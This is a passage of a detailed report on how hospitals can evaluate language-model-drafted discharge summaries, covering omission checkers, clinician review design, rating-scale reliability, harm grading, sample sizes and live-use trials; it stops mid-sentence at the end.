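The thresholds are low because the researchers chose them to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that they would miss on average at most 15% of a document's omissions. They set the thresholds using documents in which GPT-5 had already labeled the omissions. This requires at least 19 labeled documents. A pair of thresholds that misses 15% on average could have as much as a 5.4% chance (0.85^18) of missing nothing in 18 documents. With 19 documents, that chance is at most 4.6%, below the 5% that the confidence level allows.

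The researchers had to set the importance and coverage thresholds together. When they set the importance threshold first and then added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the system missed 49.8% of the omissions in the hospital courses.

With both calibrated, the average share missed was 10.4% for hospital courses and 9.1% for a hospital's private discharge summaries. But the guarantee covers only this average:

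- It does not cover each document. The system still missed at least one omission in 63% of the hospital courses and 94% of the private discharge summaries. In one hospital course in ten, it missed more than a quarter.
- It counts all omissions equally, so a missed blood culture weighs no more than a missed detail of the patient's history.
- It applies to omissions as GPT-5 labeled them, using one clinician-written summary per stay as a guide to what mattered.
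- It assumes that new documents resemble those used for calibration, so a hospital has to calibrate the system on its own records.

Clinicians still have to read most of the source sentences. For hospital courses, the system showed them 62%, about 71 of 115. For the private discharge summaries it showed 66%, about 236 of 359, and about a fifth of those repeated text it had already shown. In 16 hospital courses that clinicians also labeled, GPT-5 marked 15% of the source sentences as omissions. At that rate, only about one in five of the sentences shown would be a real omission, and the clinician would have to read the other four to find N3.

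The small trial of CARE's flags also covered omissions, in 75 reviews of consultation notes and hospital courses, 37 of them with flags. Without flags, the three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, the clinician or the system identified 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. Much of the gain came from counting the system's own flags. The clinicians themselves found 60.3% with flags, an increase that could be due to chance. In an automatic check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without flags, so the trial gives little evidence that the flags led to more complete summaries.

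### Learning salience from past summaries

A judge that rates every sentence also needs more computation as the record gets longer. Lin and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict what a clinician would put in the brief hospital course. They used 5,000 internal medicine admissions from a large academic medical center: 3,500 for training, 750 for tuning and 750 for testing. The source notes had 2.9 million sentences.

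GPT-5-mini compared each sentence in the record with the hospital course that the clinician had written for that stay. It labelled 5.9% of the sentences as stated directly in the hospital course, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. The researchers counted the first two groups as salient. They trained their model, OmitEHR, to predict whether a sentence was salient from its wording, its place in the record, the type of note, the time left until discharge and the other sentences from the stay.

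For a new draft, the system works in three steps:

1. The model ranks all the sentences in the notes by predicted salience and keeps the top 100, counting exact repeats once.
2. An LLM judge checks whether the draft covers each of the 100.
3. The system lists the sentences that the draft does not cover, with the most salient first.

The researchers measured the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen salient sentence ranks above a randomly chosen unimportant one. A score of 0.5 is chance. Ranking sentences by how often they recurred in the notes scored 0.506, further evidence that repetition is a poor guide to salience in hospital records. OmitEHR scored 0.828, and GPT-5-mini, prompted to estimate each sentence's salience, scored 0.806.

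The clinical test used 25 of the test admissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a hospital course for each, and two board-certified clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates from OmitEHR and the top ten from a system in which GPT-5-mini rated salience. They did not know which system produced each list.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rating every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC against GPT-5-mini's labels, 750 admissions | 0.828 | 0.806 |
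| AUROC against clinicians' labels, 300 sentences | 0.820 | 0.857 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both clinicians | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The first two rows rank the systems in opposite orders, and neither result is conclusive. The 750 admissions favor OmitEHR because their labels are the kind it learned to predict. On the 300 sentences that clinicians labeled, the prompted judge scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians' review is better evidence for OmitEHR, though its advantage appears only further down the list of candidates. At least one clinician confirmed 48% of OmitEHR's top candidates and 52% of the other system's.

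OmitEHR cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, depending on the judge, and took under 20 seconds. The full LLM system cost about six times as much. OmitEHR's coverage check uses 100 sentences however long the patient was in hospital, so its cost stays roughly fixed.

### Why 5.6 confirmed omissions is not a detection rate

The review measured precision, the share of flagged sentences that were real omissions. OmitEHR's precision was 56% if one clinician's confirmation is enough and 28% if both have to agree. The review did not measure recall, the share of all the omissions in a summary that the system flagged. Clinicians would have had to read the whole record, about 580 sentences per admission, and Lin and colleagues did not have the resources for this. Finding 5.6 omissions in a summary is excellent if there are six, but if there are 30, the system misses about four in five.

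Comparing the two systems is a little more informative because both screened the same 25 summaries, so the one that found more omissions probably missed fewer. But the researchers removed only exact repeats, and several flagged sentences can describe the same missing fact in different words, so 5.6 sentences may represent fewer than 5.6 missing facts.

Recall also seems limited. The top 100 sentences contained on average only 52% of the salient sentences in a stay, so nearly half never reached the coverage check. Many of those probably repeated facts that were in the top 100. But if a fact appears only once, such as a pending test, the check misses it when that sentence is outside the top 100.

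Disagreement between clinicians also limits what any such test can show. Two clinicians labeled whether the hospital course contained the content of each of the 300 sentences. They agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.647. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Even the coverage half of the problem therefore has no fully settled answer. GPT-5-mini's kappa with the two clinicians was lower, at 0.454 and 0.414. With labels this uncertain, the gap between 0.828 and 0.806 is weak evidence of which system is closer to clinical judgment.

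The clinicians agreed even less on whether a flagged sentence was a real omission, which also requires judging its importance. Kappa was 0.43 for OmitEHR's candidates and 0.18 for the other system's. The clinicians judged most of the rejected candidates too unimportant to include. A hospital that reports a number of omissions should therefore say how many clinicians had to agree, since that choice halves the count here.

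A hospital can estimate recall with less work by adapting the method of Fox and colleagues. Clinicians delete one important fact from each of a few dozen complete summaries and count how often the checker flags the omission. Planted gaps are more clear-cut than real ones, so this estimate will probably be too high.

### When the training summaries share the same gap

OmitEHR learns from past summaries which sentences clinicians include, and these are not always the ones they should include. It learns to ignore routine lines such as "All other systems reviewed and are negative," but it can also learn to ignore important facts that busy clinicians habitually forget. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinician-written summaries may lack important information.

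Pending tests are a likely example, since 65% of the summaries in Kripalani and colleagues' review left them out. If the training summaries omitted them as often, a sentence like N3 would count as salient about 35% of the time. The average for all sentences was 36%, so the model would learn that a pending blood culture is about as important as the average line in the record. A sentence has to rank in the top sixth to reach the coverage check in an average stay. N3 would probably rank too low, and the system would approve the draft without checking for the cultures.

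With only four notes, as in the invented case, every sentence would be in the top 100 and the system would list N3. In a real record, N3 would be ranked against hundreds of other sentences. The hospital's documentation habits could raise or lower its rank. If clinicians list pending tests in another section of the discharge summary, the hospital course may rarely mention them, and a model trained only on the hospital course would rank them even lower.

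The same habit can affect CARE less directly, because GPT-5 judged each sentence's importance partly from the clinician's summary. If that summary left out the cultures, GPT-5 may have labeled them unimportant, and the guarantee would then not cover their omission. The methods of Fox and Schumacher avoid this problem because they judge importance by written rules or by the effect on the diagnosis, not by what past clinicians wrote.

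A hospital that uses a learned model to keep costs low can add a short list of items that the system always checks, regardless of how salient the model predicts they are. Tests pending at discharge, new and stopped drugs, and appointments are obvious candidates, and record systems already hold much of this as structured data. The hospital can also use pending tests to measure recall directly. The laboratory system records which results were outstanding when each patient left, so the hospital can find the drafts that omit them and count how many the checker flags.

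## Designing a clinician review

Automatic checkers miss many errors and flag many sound statements, so a hospital still needs clinicians to read a sample of drafts before it adopts a drafting tool. The design of the review determines which errors they can find. Reviewers who saw the invented patient's draft without the notes would probably rate it highly and not notice that the blood cultures are missing.

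### Choosing the reviewers and what they see

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a study at the University of California, San Francisco, is a useful example. Twenty-two attending physicians reviewed two narratives for each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a physician and one by a language model. Fourteen were hospitalists, who searched for errors because they treat patients on the wards and are used to reading inpatient notes. The other eight were three primary care physicians and five doctors from skilled nursing facilities, who receive such summaries. All 22 rated quality.

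The receiving doctors valued brevity. Primary care physicians gave the model's narratives 3.51 out of 5 for concision and the physician-written ones 3.07, and nursing-facility doctors gave them 4.18 and 3.62. All three groups of doctors found the model's narratives less comprehensive. A hospital that asks only its own ward doctors won't learn how well a draft serves primary care physicians. But primary care physicians can't tell what is missing without the notes, so a review needs both them and the ward doctors.

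Reviewers also need practice. The San Francisco team tested its reviewers on two trial stays, and eight had to repeat the training on classifying errors.

**Blinding.** Reviewers who know that a machine wrote a text may judge it more harshly or more leniently, so the team did not tell them whether a physician or a machine wrote each narrative. The reviewers may sometimes have guessed, because the physicians' narratives had more abbreviations and more blanked-out names and dates. A hospital can check the blinding by asking reviewers at the end to guess who wrote each text. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked.

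An error count is hard to interpret without physician-written narratives for comparison. The model's 2.91 errors per narrative seem less alarming beside the physicians' 1.82. The comparison is fair only if reviewers check both texts against the notes.

When reviewers check summaries against the full notes, true facts in the physician's text can look like hallucinations if the notes don't include them. Reviewers counted 0.31 hallucinations per physician narrative and 0.23 per model narrative, a difference that could be due to chance. The treating doctor could say which of these facts were true, but would recognize the summary, so the review would not be blind. A hospital can have blinded reviewers mark statements as "not in the notes" and then ask the treating doctor about only those.

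### Rating scales and the PDSQI-9

Reviewers can rate a summary on a scale, count its errors, or do both. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes the PDSQI-9, the best-documented scale for machine-written summaries. The scale's developers, mainly at the University of Wisconsin, adapted a questionnaire for physicians' notes and added items on citations and stigmatizing language. Epic, which sells the kind of drafting tools the scale would test, also helped develop it.

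Seven physicians trained on example cases and then made 779 ratings of summaries from a pool of 200 written by GPT-4o and two weaker models. Each summary condensed three to five earlier notes for a doctor about to see the patient in clinic. The median time per rating, including reading the notes, was about 11 minutes for junior physicians and 10 for senior ones. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on the 48 summaries used to compare them.

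| Attribute | What the reviewer judges | Reliability of the raters' average (ICC) | Agreement between individual raters (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Citations are present and appropriate | 0.947 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | Brief, without repetition | 0.911 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | Covers all pertinent issues | 0.793 | 0.421 |
| Organized | Structure helps the reader follow the course | 0.792 | 0.400 |
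| Accurate | Free of incorrect information | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Useful | Relevant and informative | 0.751 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient's state | 0.611 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | Clear and unambiguous | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| All attributes | | 0.867 | 0.575 |

The ninth attribute, stigmatizing language, is a yes-or-no item, and the raters agreed unanimously on 87% of the summaries.

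In both columns, 1 is perfect. Krippendorff's alpha compares how much individual raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) in the table describes the average score from several raters, which is steadier because their individual quirks partly cancel out. A standard formula links the two kinds of figure, where r is the reliability of one rater:

Reliability of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

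An ICC of 0.867 for five raters corresponds to 0.57 for one rater, almost the same as the alpha. Two raters would reach about 0.72. A hospital that quotes 0.867 for the scale but assigns one reviewer to each summary therefore overstates how reliable its scores are.

Physicians agreed most on citations and brevity, which are easy to see, and much less on accuracy and thoroughness, which matter more for safety. Agreement in a hospital may be even lower. The researchers told the models to put errors into some of the summaries to get a wide range of scores, and raters agree more easily when quality varies a lot. If a hospital tests one reasonably good tool, most of its drafts will be of similar quality. In the study, for example, almost every summary was easy to read, and alpha for "comprehensible" was only 0.146.

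The notes from a hospital stay are also longer than the inputs in the Wisconsin test, which had a median of about 5,100 tokens, less than half the average for a Columbia stay. Within the test, longer notes were associated with lower thoroughness scores and more disagreement about thoroughness.

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) reports an even wider gap between the two kinds of figure. Thirty-one clinicians in Belgium each reviewed GPT-4o's summaries of the same 30 altered discharge letters. The ICC was 0.945, but the median kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.36. If the ICC describes the average of all 31 reviewers, the formula gives 0.36 for one reviewer, the same as the median kappa. Deschepper attributes the high ICC partly to the many layout questions, to which nearly everyone answered yes. Reviewers agreed least about the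 medication section, which also had the most hallucinations.

### Why a good average needs an error count beside it

On the PDSQI-9, the draft for the invented patient would deserve full marks for being accurate, succinct and comprehensible. Only its score for thoroughness would fall, so its average would still be high.

A total score can hide missing information in real reviews too. Mehri and colleagues had eight blinded clinicians rate 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by the Dutch hospital's drafting tool. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both kinds, because the tool's lower scores for completeness were offset by higher scores for concision. When asked separately about trust, both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the tool's in 85.3%, and the reviewers rejected nine of the tool's summaries outright.

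A hospital can use a rating scale to measure how readable and useful a draft is, but to judge safety it needs a list of errors, each with its severity. In San Francisco, reviewers rated the overall quality of the model's narratives 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' 3.77, a difference that could be due to chance, but the model's narratives had 60% more errors. Average ratings also hid serious problems in the handoff study by Hartman and colleagues.

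### Two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements

Even careful reviewers with the same material find different errors. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians independently mark the source sentences that a summary should have covered but did not. Scored against one clinician's marks, the other's had an F1 of 0.85 on hospital courses and 0.72 on consultation notes.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how the hospital combines the two reviewers' lists of errors. Suppose each reviewer independently finds 60% of the serious errors. Keeping every error that either found would catch 84%, while keeping only those that both found would catch 36%. The San Francisco team kept every error, and a third physician merged the duplicates. This approach also keeps objections that only one reviewer would make, so a third clinician should check those against the notes.

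When both reviewers found the same error, the team averaged their harm scores, which can hide one reviewer's warning. If one reviewer considers the missing cultures potentially fatal and the other expects them to cause only inconvenience, a hospital should record both scores and discuss why they differ.

Two separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 serious errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. B found two-thirds of A's errors, so B probably found about two-thirds of all the errors, which puts the total at about 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. The number missed is likely to be higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for the other.

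A high percentage of agreement between reviewers means little by itself, because reviewers will often agree by chance when errors are rare. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reviewers initially agreed on 95.8% of judgments about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions. They judged ten aspects of each visit, and most of these contained no error. Two reviewers who each flagged a random 8% of items would agree 85% of the time.

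### What reviewers found in machine-written summaries

In the San Francisco discharge study, GPT-4 Turbo's errors were mostly omissions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found a similar pattern with the newer GPT-5.1, which wrote up senior physicians' first ward rounds with poisoned patients.

| Errors per text | GPT-4 Turbo, discharge narratives | Physicians, discharge narratives | GPT-5.1, ward-round records | Physicians, ward-round records |
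|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 1.38 |

In both studies, the models omitted about twice as much as the physicians but did not invent more. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* also evaluates DeepSeek-V3.2, which made 2.56 errors per record. The studies' tasks differ too much to tell whether GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-4 Turbo. Developers have since released much stronger models than any of these.

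The emergency department study by Williams and colleagues used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, to summarize 100 randomly chosen visits by patients who then went home.

| Summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 10% |
| An inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| A hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| An omission | 47% | 50% |

Each summary condensed a single note of about 800 words, a far easier task than summarizing a hospital stay. The study had no physician-written summaries for comparison, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better than 33%.

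Before the study, the hospital had blanked out details that could identify patients. GPT-4 filled in the blanks with made-up details, which accounted for 15 of its 48 hallucinations. Reviewers therefore need drafts made from the original notes, which usually means running the test inside the hospital's secure system.

Many of the other hallucinations were follow-up arrangements and advice on when to return. Williams and colleagues considered much of this appropriate for the patient, and excluding it along with the filled-in blanks raised the share of error-free summaries to 47%. Some of it is still dangerous. One summary listed rheumatology and neurology follow-up that was not in the note, so a family doctor who read it would have no reason to make the referrals.

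*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reported the often-cited 46 omissions and five hallucinations in 147 chart summaries. These figures are counts of comments that physicians chose to make. Ten emergency and primary care physicians in San Diego tried an Epic tool that summarizes a patient's earlier notes, and they could comment on each summary. Two colleagues then sorted the comments into categories, with a kappa of 0.64. Nobody checked every summary against the chart, so the summaries may contain many errors that no one mentioned.

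The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens of notes and summary together. Technical limits were the subject of 27 comments, including one from a physician whose summary covered just two notes. The comments were still more informative than the tool's built-in rating, which was positive for 133 of 208 summaries. Kahl and colleagues found that some positively rated summaries had critical comments. One reported hallucination described a severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate, which could delay treatment.

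In the neonatal study by Singh and colleagues, the model that wrote the summaries also scored them, so the study wasn't a clinician review. The model judged five qualities for each of the 72 items on the clinicians' list, making 360 judgments per summary, far more than clinicians could make for 401 stays. It gave its own summaries 0.93 for accuracy and the clinicians' summaries 0.75. A hospital could use such a list and have two blinded clinicians score a random sample of the same summaries to see whether their scores agree with the model's.

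### Grading how serious an error is

Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, so reviewers should also grade each one by severity. Few studies do this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

Both San Francisco studies adapted a scale from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It runs from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (death), with 1 for distress or inconvenience, 2 for additional treatment, 3 for temporary harm and 4 for permanent harm. In the emergency study, one senior physician graded GPT-4's errors, which averaged 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, which scored 6, GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions, one of an emergency stroke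 alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

The average harm per error is misleading because trivial errors lower it. A draft with one error graded 6 has a mean of 6. Adding nine harmless errors lowers the mean to 0.6, although the draft is now worse. This helps explain why the average harm per error in the discharge study was almost the same for the model (1.35) and the physicians (1.34). Multiplying by the number of errors gives 3.9 points of potential harm per model narrative and 2.4 per physician narrative. When reviewers graded whole narratives instead, the model scored 0.84 and the physicians 0.36.

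The grade also depends on whether the reviewer is grading single errors or whole narratives. Six errors in the model's narratives scored 4 or more, compared with five in the physicians'. But only one whole model narrative reached 4, and no physician narrative did. The hospital should therefore decide before the review whether one serious error makes a summary unsafe, as it should in the invented patient's case.

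Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, use a method from the regulation of medical devices. Reviewers work in three steps:

1. They mark each error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrects it, and as minor otherwise.
2. They grade the possible consequence of a major error on five levels, from inconvenience to one patient up to the deaths of several. They also grade its likelihood on five levels, from under 1% of notes to over 90%.
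3. They look up the combination in a grid, which gives the overall risk.

The researchers applied the scheme to notes, most of them written by GPT-4, of simulated primary care consultations. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, two to each note, and senior clinicians settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
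| Share graded major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note (calculated) | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, with about one major hallucination for every five notes. They emphasize that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but omissions were so much more common that there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The averages combine 18 experiments with better and worse prompts, so they don't describe any one tool.

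All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they tested, and its senior clinicians settled the grades. They conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than human note-takers. However, the human error rates came from an earlier study with different reviewers, and the company picked its best versions after seeing the results. In the company's own test of clinicians' notes, those notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

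The division into major and minor is simple enough for other hospitals to use. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from Japan, applied it and graded ten of 19 hallucinations as major. The likelihood levels suit discharge summaries less well. An error in 0.9% of summaries would count as "very low" likelihood, but in a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year it would affect 180 patients.

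### How many summaries to review

Suppose reviewers read 100 randomly chosen drafts and find no serious error. If one draft in 100 has such an error, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the result would not be surprising. If three in 100 have one, the chance is 0.97^100, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the review therefore rules out rates above about 3% and nothing lower. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

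Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of summaries reviewed without a serious error

| Drafts reviewed, none with a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Drafts with a serious error per year, at 20,000 discharges | Reviewers' time, two per draft at 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 600 | 37 hours |
| 300 | 1% | up to 200 | 110 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 60 | 367 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 20 | 1,100 hours |

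The times are based on the Wisconsin figure for a handful of clinic notes, and hospital stays would take longer to review. The true number of dangerous drafts may also be far below 600. Clinicians may correct some of these drafts before signing, but only a test under working conditions can measure how many.

The rule assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of the serious errors, a clean sample of 100 rules out only rates above 5%, or 1,000 drafts a year. Smaller samples rule out even less. The test set used by Carenzo and colleagues had nine stays, and a clean result on nine is compatible with an error rate of 28%. Each experiment by Asgari and colleagues covered 25 consultations. An error that never appears in 25 notes could still occur in 11% of notes, a rate they class as medium likelihood.

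Finding a serious error doesn't make the estimate much more precise. In the San Francisco study, one of the 100 model narratives was potentially seriously harmful, which is compatible with a rate of up to 4.7%. None of the physicians' narratives was, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, so the study can't show which narratives are safer in this respect. If 2% of drafts and 1% of physicians' summaries had a serious error, a hospital would need to review about 2,300 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

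### Adding more of the difficult stays

A hospital that can't do thousands of reviews can sample more heavily from the stays where errors are likely. Suppose a fifth of its stays are complex, and 4% of the drafts for those stays have a serious error, compared with 0.5% for the rest. The overall rate is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1.2%, which is 240 of 20,000 drafts a year.

| Sample of 100 drafts | Serious errors expected | Chance of finding none |
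|---|---|---|
| Random (about 20 complex) | 1.2 | 30% |
| Enriched (80 complex) | 3.3 | 3.5% |

The enriched sample reveals much more about what goes wrong, but applying its raw error rate of 3.3% to all discharges would give 660 dangerous drafts a year instead of 240. The hospital can correct for this by calculating the rate separately for complex and simple stays and weighting each by its share of all discharges. But this sample has only 20 simple stays. Even if all 20 drafts are free of serious errors, up to 14% of simple drafts could have one, and simple stays make up most of the hospital's discharges.

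Enrichment can also distort a comparison with physicians. Physicians probably also make more mistakes after long, complicated stays, so a tool might do well compared with them on those stays and badly on routine ones.

The correction works only if the hospital knows how it drew the sample. Carenzo and colleagues' clinical team chose 52 stays by hand to vary the specialty, complexity and length of stay. This gives a broad range of cases but no basis for calculating a rate for the whole hospital. Drawing stays at random within groups that the record system can identify, such as stays over ten days, avoids the problem.

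The San Francisco study narrowed its sample instead of enriching it, including only stays of three to six days and leaving out patients who moved between specialties and stays with too many notes for the model. Of 145,501 stays, 6,189 (about 4%) qualified, and a drafting tool probably does best on these.

A hospital with time for 300 reviews could draw 200 stays at random to estimate the overall error rate, and 100 from groups where an error would do the most harm, such as patients who leave with a test pending or a new anticoagulant. The invented patient belongs to both groups. The hospital should report the two results separately, because a combined rate would describe neither its stays overall nor the high-risk groups.

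## Testing the summaries in daily hospital use

A blinded review measures the text that a drafting tool produces, but the family doctor receives the text that a clinician has edited and signed. The clinician may correct a dangerous draft, sign it without reading it closely, or add a new mistake. A hospital therefore has to test the draft and the clinician together:

Signed summaries with a serious error ≈ drafts with a serious error × share of those errors that clinicians miss + errors that clinicians add

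Suppose that 2% of drafts have a serious error, compared with 1% of the summaries that clinicians write by hand, and that editing adds no errors. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would get these results:

| How clinicians produce the summaries | Signed summaries with a serious error per year |
|---|---|
| Edit drafts and catch 80% of the errors | 80 |
| Edit drafts and catch 50% | 200 |
| Edit drafts and catch 27% | 292 |
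| Write by hand | 200 |

The tool is safer than writing by hand only if clinicians catch more than half of its serious errors. A better model may not help if it makes clinicians less careful. If only 1% of its drafts had a serious error but clinicians caught 10% of those errors, 180 summaries with serious errors would go out each year. With the worse model and a catch rate of 60%, 160 would go out.

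### Automation bias and planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If the invented patient's draft says "Blood cultures negative", the physician could look up the result in seconds, but may not bother because everything else in the draft is right. Physicians seem prone to this in a related task. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, describes a study in which physicians missed errors in model-written replies to patients, and 75% of the 20 participants believed the drafts were safe. The researchers suspected that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine.

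A hospital can measure how much its clinicians miss by planting errors:

1. Take drafts that reviewers have found sound, and load them into a test copy of the record system so that nothing reaches a real chart.
2. Plant one error in some of them. For the invented patient, this could be "Stopped apixaban", "Blood cultures negative" or a missing sentence about the cultures.
3. Ask the clinicians who normally write the summaries to edit and sign the drafts in the time they usually have.
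4. Count the planted errors that are still in the signed text, separately for each kind of error.

A low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias, because people also skim text by colleagues. To tell automation bias from ordinary skimming, the hospital can give a second group the same flawed drafts, labeled as a colleague's work. A third group can write the summaries from scratch. If 30% of the edited drafts and 30% of the summaries written from scratch omit the cultures, the drafts didn't make that omission more common.

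Planted errors should be rare, since clinicians who find one in every other draft will start looking for them. But estimating a catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 of them. If one draft in ten contains a planted error, clinicians would have to edit 1,000 drafts, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each.

### Three minutes to edit a hospital course

The New York University study compared how physicians edited model-written and physician-written texts, though it planted no errors in them. Small and colleagues randomly chose 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days. Each stay had a hospital course written by the patient's own clinicians and a draft from Epic's early tool. Ten resident physicians had ten minutes to read the patient's record and then three minutes to improve each text, without knowing who or what had written it. Eight senior physicians,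 also blinded, compared the edited versions, and two judged each pair.

| | Model-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of the text changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The share changed is a form of edit distance. It is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the original text into the edited one, divided by the length of the longer text.

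Small and colleagues conclude from the smaller share that the model's texts were closer to the hospital's quality standard. The senior physicians' ratings support this for completeness, where the edited model versions scored 3 points better on a scale from −10 to 10. However, the physicians' versions had fewer confabulations. The raters preferred them on this point in 52 of 200 comparisons, preferred the model's in 19, and saw no difference in the rest. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52.

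The residents may have changed less in the model's texts because they contained fewer errors, or because fluent text gave the residents fewer reasons to stop and check. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the study can't show which. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one of several possible causes, along with the tool itself, which often confused the order of events. They did not grade how harmful the remaining errors were, and they acknowledge that three minutes may not have been enough. The two raters of a pair gave exactly the same answer only 26% to 47% of the time.

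Edit distance is a poor measure of safety even when the difference is clear. Suppose the invented patient's draft matches the 14-word reference except that it has "Stopped apixaban" instead of "Started apixaban". Correcting the error changes three of 105 characters, or 3%. Deleting the harmless sentence "Patient resting comfortably, no acute distress" from a draft that otherwise matches the reference would change 31% of its characters.

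Many of the edits clinicians make to drafted discharge summaries don't correct errors. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of these edits, separates out those that only reflect a clinician's preferences and those that add information missing from the notes. The added information may be essential, such as a cardiology appointment the clinician arranged by phone, but adding it raises the draft's edit distance even if the draft made the best possible use of the notes.

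Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports ratings from the South Korean study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, in which six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases. The drafts they edited scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for their handwritten notes.

### Which errors doctors catch

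*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 preprint of a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department. The researchers counted the errors that remained after doctors had edited the drafts. They assigned 153 children either to documents that staff assembled from standard templates or to drafts by an open model running inside the hospital. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with a model's draft.

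| Error in the drafts | Number | Doctors corrected | Left in the signed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice if the summary describes an event that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it is usually a real medical term in a plausible place. For instance, "MS" can mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. A doctor who reads "history of multiple sclerosis" in a tidy paragraph has little reason to look for the original "MS".

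The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained in the signed texts. A hospital that tracked only edits would have concluded that the doctors were checking carefully.

The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records serious. But only 58 of those records came from the model's group, so by the rule of three its serious error rate could still be as high as about 5%. About a quarter of the children dropped out of the analysis, which may have changed the results. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well. The trial is encouraging for short visits, but less so for hospital stays, where the person signing often did not see most of what happened.

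### Ten weeks of live use at Stanford

Grolleau and colleagues tested their MedAgentBrief system on real discharges. Every night from August 1 to October 11, 2025, it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft hospital courses for the patients on a 24-bed Stanford unit at Sequoia Hospital. The 11 physicians got the drafts by secure email each morning and could use, edit or ignore them. They used text from the drafts in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

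The main outcome was how much harm the physicians thought each unedited draft could cause. They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts, potential for moderate harm in one and potential for severe harm in none, which leaves 11 with potential for mild harm. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports 21 such drafts, but the total would then be 110.

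The draft with moderate potential for harm correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor might have stopped the tablets once the infection seemed to be over. Independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk.

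These figures probably understate the harm in the drafts for two reasons:

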